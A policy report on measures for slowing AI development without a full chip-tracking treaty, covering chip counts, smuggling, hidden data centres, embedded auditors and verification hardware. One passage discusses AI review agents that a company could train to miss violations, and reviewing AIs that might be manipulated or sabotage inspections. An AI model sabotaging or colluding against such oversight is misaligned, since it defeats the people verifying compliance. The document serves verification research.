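# Fallback measures for slowing AI development when a full compute deal cannot be enforced

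## What a full compute deal requires

Proposals to slow or stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development usually target compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The most detailed proposals depend on a full compute deal, an international agreement under which governments locate nearly all advanced AI chips and verify what the owners do with them. No such agreement exists. Governments that cannot get one can still use fallback measures, which are slowdown rules that work without locating every chip or verifying every use. How much a fallback measure gives up depends on what a full deal would have achieved and what it assumes.

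### Why the plans act on chips

AI progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms, the methods and code that turn compute into a capable system. Because an algorithm is information, a researcher can publish it or take it to a new employer, and then nobody can reverse its spread. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, and building a leading AI system takes thousands of them.

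AI chips also come from very few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which one American firm, Nvidia, designs the vast majority of AI chips and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same figure for TSMC. One company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing capacity at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. China also has an emerging supply chain of its own. Still, a regulator who wants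 to count AI chips can start from a short list of companies, and no such list exists for algorithms.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its database by around 1 million H100e, about 5% of its estimated world total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million.

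Owners use these chips for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of individual calculations it takes. Training starts with pre-training, a long phase on huge datasets, followed by post-training, which refines the result. Inference means running a finished model to get answers or work from it, without changing its parameters.

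AI R&D, the work of making AI systems more capable, uses compute for both training and inference. It includes training runs and smaller experiments, and companies also run their own models as programmers and research assistants. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, divides a company's compute between external inference (running finished models for outside customers), safety research, and capabilities R&D, which covers training, experiments and the AI systems that help with both. It is hard for outsiders to know how much goes to each. The group lists this allocation among the facts that companies could start sharing with the public or with third parties.

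But even a small share of compute could support a great deal of research. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company at the end of 2027 would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times faster than a human. This projection is speculative, but if anything like it comes true, monitoring only large training runs will miss much of the research.

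### The full halt that MIRI researchers propose

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the text of a treaty to halt AI development. MIRI is a non-profit that regards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban building AI systems more capable than today's until the parties agree to lift the ban, which the group expects could take decades.

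The core of the draft is a set of limits on training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use FLOP as a proxy. The right-hand column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100 chips using 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed.

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
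|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | Ban | From 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars | From 2 years |

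The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

The table uses 16 chips because that is the most computing power the draft lets anyone keep in an unmonitored place. Any larger set of chips, whether in one building or linked by a fast network, must move to a site that the government has declared to the other parties. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule spares nearly all private individuals, and an owner who stayed under it would need two years to reach the main ban's threshold. The limit on older models is weaker. The 73 days in the table, which are scaled up from the other two times, mean that the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could push an existing open model past its limit in about ten weeks. That would break the treaty, but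 no inspectors would be there to see it. Scher and colleagues allow that the cap may have to come down, for example to 8 H100e.

Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners could keep serving existing models from the declared sites. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

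The most contentious part is the restriction on research. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would become less effective over time without such a ban. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the treaty leaves unrestricted, would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years. Some advances also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own. So the draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, on chip manufacturing and on chip design. It does not restrict applied research such as drug discovery. Enforcement would rely on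 interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider workable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

An executive council would run the deal, with the United States and China as its first members. Every new measure would need both countries' approval, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions.

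### The managed slowdown in AI 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released a rival design called *AI 2040: Plan A*, written as a year-by-year scenario. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, describes how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips, partly by looking for giant data centres and partly through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Then they move the chips into licensed data centres, which he calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. Alexander reports that the group expects to track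 down 98.5% of existing chips. The figure is second-hand, since he wrote the post in his own name without the group's official endorsement, but the design depends on finding roughly that share.

Plan A includes a temporary pause in training, during which, the AI Futures Project explains, governments refit data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Training then resumes. Astral Codex Ten describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together from the early 2030s, with the existing companies still building the models. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. They keep those systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. They go further only when that problem looks solved.

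Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping. Treaties don't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If a halt collapses before anyone has used the time, the race resumes from the same place. During the halt, someone may be working in secret with the missing 1.5% of chips, which the group thinks would take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage. Hardware and algorithms also keep improving until a university-sized cluster is enough to train something dangerous, and then no inspection system can enforce the halt.

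Scher and colleagues acknowledge that agreements fail. They differ from Plan A on how hard alignment is. They think a pause of, say, five years might not be enough, and that handing the problem to early human-level AI systems would be an irresponsible gamble because those systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough. A reader who expects the treaty to hold and alignment to be hard will lean towards the halt, while one who expects the treaty to break down within ten or fifteen years has reason to prefer Plan A.

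The two designs also differ on algorithms. MIRI's researchers would ban the dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project recommends "total research transparency", under which all AI research becomes public. Publication removes much of the reward for racing ahead and makes cheating easier to detect, but it also gives every new method to anyone hiding chips. A secret project would then need little besides chips to reach the frontier, so Plan A needs chip tracking at least as much as the halt does, even though it permits far more AI development.

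A halt needs more complete tracking than Plan A does. The missing 1.5% of today's stock of about 20 million H100e would be around 300,000. If the owner could run them as one cluster, they would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in under an hour, on the assumptions in the table above. Plan A can work for some years with that many chips untracked because the legal projects keep advancing ahead of the hidden one. Under a halt, the legal projects stop advancing, so the hidden one can catch up.

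### What both deals take for granted

Both designs require a count of existing chips, control over new ones, a way to verify what the chips are doing, and the consent of the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues argue that a deal must count existing chips as well as track new ones from the factory. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some chips. Chips that the parties have not located or cannot monitor are untracked compute (the AI Futures Project calls it "dark compute"). There is already reason to think that the amount is not trivial. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, though inspectors might be able to find some of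 those chips.

Control over new chips matters more with every month that a deal takes to negotiate. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, about 70% of the capacity a year from now will come from chips that have not yet been made. Controlling new chips seems harder than Astral Codex Ten suggests. It calls the task easy because all the relevant designers and factories are in the United States, China or places under their strong influence, but the most important factories are in Taiwan, whose status the two countries dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, much as it does under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which it has not joined. If monitoring proved impossible, they see a complete ban on making AI chips as the alternative.

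Verifying how chips are used depends on the chip count, because inspectors can learn little about a chip without physical access to it. Their basic task is to tell training from inference. Engineers have designs for this, such as the network taps and random checks in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, but Alexander estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it was safe to let people keep running existing models, because the models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. This becomes less true as models can do more research by themselves. Inspectors would then have the harder task of finding out what each model was working on, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might become impossible.

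A full deal also requires the consent of the United States and China. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Plan A argues that China might accept because it shares some of the fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It offers no comparable argument for the United States, and Alexander says openly that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat". Other countries matter less at the start, but Scher and colleagues think a deal that bound only the two leading countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

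Any one of these four conditions can fail on its own. Two governments might sign a deal and then find that too many chips are missing, or they might locate the chips but have no trustworthy way to see what runs on them. A new factory might operate outside the system, or one of the governments might refuse to sign. This report covers what those who want a slowdown can still do when one of these conditions fails.

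## Finding where tracking fails and how much it matters

Choosing a fallback measure starts with working out which of the four conditions has failed. Losing count of old chips and losing control of new ones both leave chips that no inspector can reach, so in practice there are three failures to tell apart. Some chips may be missing, inspectors may know where the chips are but have no reliable way to check what runs on them, or a major country may refuse to take part.

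### Telling the failures apart

Governments can find out whether chips are missing by comparing the number that factories have shipped with the number that inspectors have physically found. Sales records aren't enough, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much can be learned from public information. The data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, but Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips. The catalogue was an attempt to find the largest sites, so governments with legal powers should do much better.

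Verification fails when inspectors can enter the building and count the chips but can't tell a permitted job from a forbidden one. Governments could test for this before signing a deal by asking a friendly company to disguise a training run as inference and seeing whether the inspectors notice. A refusal to take part is usually obvious, but a government can also refuse in practice by signing and then keeping inspectors out.

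| What has failed | What governments can still do | Measures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips are missing | Monitor the chips they have found and follow new ones from the factory | Short training stops, caps on research compute, limits on AI-run research and risk thresholds, all for known companies; limits on chip supply |
| Nobody can verify use | Count chips, switch them off, put auditors inside companies | The same measures if auditors can see enough; otherwise a short shutdown of most chips, or limits on chip supply |
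| A major country stays out | Inspect companies at home and restrict what they sell abroad | Any of these measures at home, for as long as the lead lasts |

Missing chips undermine a halt of a few months less than a long one, because a hidden project needs time to catch up.

If inspectors can't verify how chips are used, they can still turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a last resort that always works, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But shutdown is expensive, and the AI Futures Project warns that if two countries tried to pause without any preparation, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. In their AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) think that people can stand in for the missing technology. They propose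 that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, and suggest that inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. This seems more likely to work at a private company than in a project whose staff answer to the government that is cheating.

If a major country stays out of the deal, the others can still regulate their own companies. How much time they gain depends on their lead, which is how long the absent country would need to reach their current capability.

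### Smuggled chips are not the same as hidden chips

The best-documented missing chips are those smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt to count them, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached that range in two ways. The first counts chips diverted from the legal market. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e, almost 90% of it in two cases involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of resale vendors in China by the number of chips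 each sells in a year. With an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman, this gave 700,000.

The weakest part of the estimate is the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%, a figure partly influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The final range is also narrower than either route gives, because the researchers averaged the two. Both routes use some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000, but that estimate is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because it and the resale route both build on a study of smuggling in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

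Newer evidence is more informative about the routes than about the total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly, and it believes its findings are almost certainly an understatement.

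These figures don't measure how many chips China could hide from a treaty. Smugglers hide chips from American export authorities, but selling them inside China is legal, and dozens of dealers have advertised them online. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order, meant for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough for Nvidia to send its own staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. If the Chinese government signed a deal, it could order such owners to declare their chips, and many would have little reason to refuse. Some improperly bought chips also remain in open use because US guidance lets firms that bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep running it until further notice, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026).

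A government that planned to cheat could also divert legal chips, setting aside some from its own factories or some it had imported under licence before inspectors started counting. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much compute China could divert under Plan A, assuming that China began a competent diversion a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side of the plan well. It concluded, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

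The group's range of 0.1% to 1.4% would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e out of today's stock of about 20 million. In the scenario, the stock reaches about 200 million by the start of 2029, and the same percentages would mean 200,000 to 2.8 million. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects, and no government has tried the policies the estimate assumes. The smuggling median, at roughly 3% of world compute, is more than twice the top of the group's range. The two figures don't conflict, because most smuggled chips could turn up in a count that the Chinese government supported. Without that support, the smuggled chips would be an obvious start for a secret stock, since their sales records already end with the wrong owner.

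### How large a hidden site could be

Scattered chips are less useful than chips in one place, so it also matters how large a site someone could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory split enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping, and finding hidden sites. They then ask at what size of site each task becomes impossible. If small clusters become dangerous, they expect governments to fail at finding hidden sites but still manage the first two tasks, which involve chips inspectors already know about and a handful of factories. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, so it doesn't address how to deal with a country that refuses to take part.

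Tracking can find sites down to about 10,000 H100e if their operators don't deliberately conceal them. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1,000 H100e site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100 H100e site fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't reliably identify these sites, because even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

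The evidence for that limit is thin. It comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If an owner is trying to hide chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They put the ceiling at around a million chips, based on their judgement, rather than a count, that further work would identify most of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner. They also treat a chip as safe once its buyer is known, even though the buyer might be hiding it.

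Hiding a data center on the seabed looks unlikely. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100e. Repairs would be the main obstacle, and satellites could spot the shipyards and cable-laying vessels at work. They think a cheater would be more likely to build underground or inside a seemingly ordinary industrial site.

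### What hidden chips could train

A rough way to judge how much the missing chips matter is to calculate how long they would take to complete a large training run. The largest known runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each H100e does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, half its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, then 10,000 chips do 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, for a run of that size. The other rows below use the same calculation.

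| H100e in one cluster | Time for the run | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 years | The most that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored in one place |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | Roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find |
| 100,000 | 116 days | Top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out |
| 290,000 | 40 days | Low end of the smuggling estimate |
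| 660,000 | 18 days | Median of the smuggling estimate |
| 1.6 million | 7 days | High end of the smuggling estimate |

With the 8-bit arithmetic assumed earlier for the treaty's limits, each training time would be half as long. Either way, 16 chips are harmless for this purpose, unlike 660,000. A real project would take far longer than 18 days, because that calculation covers only one run that works the first time on chips already in one place. The project would also need compute for experiments and failed attempts, and the chips would be hard to gather. Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100e to everything that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time, while many of the documented resale orders were for a few hundred chips.

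Power is a problem at that scale, but less so for a smaller site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and Teague and colleagues estimate 150 including the network. At those rates, 660,000 H100s would need between 850 and 1,000 megawatts, though newer chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power 100,000 chips without using the public grid.

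Staff are harder to do without. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 660,000 would have one roughly every five minutes. Many repairs require technicians to unplug and clean parts by hand, and each technician is another person who might reveal the cluster.

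The size of the run is also out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Another year at that pace would bring the run to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 13 years on 10,000 chips and 72 days on 660,000. The largest runs of 2026 may well be that big, but public evidence is patchy. Epoch AI can count only announced models whose training compute it can estimate. The first model it counted above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

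A halt would end this growth, and better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips three years today would take them about one year if they started next year, and four months if they started the year after.

The sum also leaves out research by AI systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be highly confident of finding forbidden research only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Cheats might also develop a new method on secret chips and then use it for a large run on monitored ones. To catch this, inspectors would have to review permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which is much harder than measuring their size. A ban on large training runs could probably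 still work for a year or two with 10,000 chips missing, but a ban on AI-run research might not work at all.

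## Checking compliance without tracking every chip

Governments that have lost track of some chips can still check on the companies that own most of the rest. They can monitor these companies from outside, send inspectors, or attach monitoring devices to the machines. Monitoring from outside is possible today but reveals little about what the chips are doing. The devices could reveal much more without exposing company secrets, but nobody has finished building them. Inspections could start before the devices are ready if rival governments give each other enough access.

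### Watching from outside

Satellite images, electricity records and sales records help governments find chips but don't show what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues think that measuring power draw, heat and network traffic from a site's perimeter could provide some clues. These measurements are much better at confirming a shutdown, because a big site that draws almost no power can't be training anything. A complete stop is therefore easier to check from outside than a partial one.

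*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that, without a rival's help, a state can learn broadly what the rival is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but can't reliably learn the details of what its computers do. An AI deal could at least protect this kind of monitoring. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to monitor the other by its own means, including satellites, and prohibited interference with that monitoring.

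People inside a project know much more about it than outsiders do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify a deal alone. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The other three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

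Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so a government could start one quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state project is riskier than exposing a fraud, so the paper also suggests asylum for informants and their families.

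It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A project with thirty hand-picked staff might never produce an informant, while one with thousands probably would. Interviews help only if people lie badly. Lie detectors don't solve this problem, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the NSA require them for all their staff. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but whistleblowing and interviews will both fail if everyone involved is loyal or frightened.

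Inspectors also need access to buildings they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member country, and the country can't refuse, but no member has ever used this power. An AI deal could include the same right, though governments might again be reluctant to use it. Routine visits may be more useful because they don't imply that anyone has cheated.

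### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded auditor is an outside inspector with an employee's access to a company's premises, staff and records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven.

Whole-lab inspection, Choussat and Khoja's plan for the United States and China to audit each other's AI companies, extends this method to everything a company does. Inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, where they could work alongside staff and examine the hardware by hand. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

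Companies wouldn't need to build much for inspectors to check compliance. They already save logs of their experiments and of the jobs that staff submit to the computers, and according to Choussat and Khoja most of them also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. If something looked odd, inspectors could ask the employee involved about it.

No team of inspectors could read all these records. Choussat and Khoja would have AI systems search them and pass possible violations to people for review. Under their proposal, inspectors could use either the company's own AI agents or outside systems they trust. Outside systems seem safer, since a company that wanted to cheat could train its own agents to miss violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a similar AI review of company code and warns that it is difficult to ensure that the review happens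 every time it should, and that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to manipulate and not sabotaging the inspection.

With this much access, inspectors could enforce more detailed rules than a limit on the size of training runs. To restrict AI-run research, they could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, monitor how much compute the company uses to run its own models, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving new deployments. They could also compare a model's abilities before and after post-training, and block its release if it had improved too much. By reading the training data, they could see which skills it targets, and permit safety training or narrow medical work while blocking the rest.

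Some of these rules would be easier to apply than others. A job log should show whether an AI system started a training run, but it takes judgement to decide whether a dataset teaches narrow medical skills or improves the model more generally, and companies will argue about it.

Choussat and Khoja say that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed, but they report no trial of this. Inspectors can only read what staff write down, which is a particular weakness in a state project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists extra checks. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, and inspectors could test models for gains in ability that the declared work doesn't explain. The model tests are especially useful because they don't rely on the company's own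 account.

Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs inspectors know about. To rule out hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja go back to comparing producers' records with the chips at declared sites. They are confident this would show how many chips exist, but it wouldn't find the missing ones. Inspectors can therefore make up for missing verification technology only where the chips' location is known.

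Even a complete count of the large clusters would miss some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an investigation of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. There is no known way to reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, and those larger tests are easier to detect.

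### What inspectors would learn

Companies will object that foreign inspectors could steal their secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already get most of those secrets. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. If companies closed those gaps, a foreign government could still bribe or coerce staff, hack the network or plant spyware in the hardware. Even without inspections, a rival would soon learn the methods of a country that tried to race ahead.

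This answer is reasonable for broad ideas, which spread quickly, but weaker for working code. A spy may get only fragments, often late and at some risk of arrest, whereas an inspector would get the current version legally. The leading side also has more to lose, so if American companies are ahead, they will probably give away more than the United States learns in return.

AI companies also hold other people's secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and they call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. A defence ministry is unlikely to let a foreign inspector read its prompts, even if hackers might already have stolen them. A deal could exempt military work, but then nobody would check some of the most worrying uses.

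This problem has partial solutions. The AI systems that search the records could report only violations, without showing the code to a person. Companies could also ask for inspection teams from several countries, so that the members watch each other. A government that inspects only its own companies avoids most of the problem, so it could introduce whole-lab inspection at home well before any foreign government agreed to it.

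Choussat and Khoja's main precedent is nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, even around the time of the Soviet collapse, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. This shows that rivals can admit inspectors to very sensitive places. But an inspector who reads training code learns how to train the model, whereas counting warheads taught inspectors little about their design, and both countries already knew how to build them.

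### Taps that keep the data secret

Network taps could let inspectors check a company's computing jobs without reading its data. A tap copies the traffic on a network cable. On an optical fibre, a tap can be just a piece of glass that splits the light in two. Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a full checking system built around taps in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, and invites experts to point out mistakes.

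The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The company keeps the data and a list of what each batch contained. It also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that no secrets are leaking.

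Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company must load the matching data into an isolated cluster on its own premises, where the inspectors trust some of the computers and the company trusts the others. Both groups of computers check that the data fit the hashes, then re-run the job to see whether it gives the recorded result. They also check whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was allowed. Nothing leaves the cluster until both groups agree. The inspectors then learn only that the sample passed or, if it didn't, which hashes look suspicious.

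A small sample can be enough because inspectors need to catch only one violation. If a share *f* of all jobs is forbidden and inspectors re-run *n* jobs at random, the chance that they pick at least one forbidden job is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one job in 1,000 is forbidden and they re-run 3,000, the chance is 95%. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so 3,000 would be a tiny part of the total. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden job they re-run, and recognising them is the hardest part to automate. Because the hashes are permanent, inspectors can re-examine old jobs when they have better software, as long as the company has kept the data.

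If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya worries that the system will deter nobody if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a bug, and that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as cheating. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, but the draft doesn't specify a procedure.

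The system uses two sets of computers because neither government would trust the other's chips. Cankaya reports that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that works around the same problem. This design is also schematic, and it leaves open how to judge whether a declared job is allowed.

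### Data centres that can only run models

Governments could also refit data centres for inference only, as Plan A proposes. When many chips train a large model together, they must constantly exchange updates to its parameters. Running a finished model takes much less communication, since one rack of chips can often answer a request by itself and send out little more than text. Engineers could therefore remove the fast connections between racks and limit the speed of the rest. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists such limits as a way to separate permitted inference from forbidden training.

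Suppose each rack could send 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is a million megabytes, so sending it would take about 28 hours. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates many times an hour.

This conversion reveals few secrets because nobody has to read the company's data. But its effect is hard to predict, because researchers are developing training methods that need far less communication. It also does not stop the finished models from doing AI research.

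Regular memory wipes could make the speed limit more effective by deleting any training progress stored in a rack. The inspector sends the machine a short random number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allows very little time for each answer. The machine can answer in time only by reading the numbers from memory, so the memory has no room for anything else. In one test in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the processor could do about 40,900 steps in the millisecond allowed, but recalculating a missing number would have taken at least 65,536.

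Amodo Design, an engineering company, estimates that a full wipe would take about 24 hours on a system with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It extrapolated this figure rather than timing a whole rack. The company ran tests on H200 chips and a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, then filled a one-terabyte disk in about 95 minutes and scaled that time up to 15 terabytes. Wiping the disks takes up nearly all of the 24 hours. Without them, Amodo Design estimates 43 minutes for a GB200 compute tray, one of the units that slot into a rack, so a data centre that kept its disks elsewhere could wipe its racks much faster. The wipe would still be incomplete, because the wiping software itself takes up some memory, which Amodo Design hopes to keep below about one gigabyte. The company also has not yet worked out how to wipe the network switches.

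### How close the technology is

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to network taps. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, and optical taps inside the building about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outer taps and $20–150 million for the inner ones. The outer taps would capture requests, answers and operators' commands, while the inner ones could also capture the traffic between chips during training.

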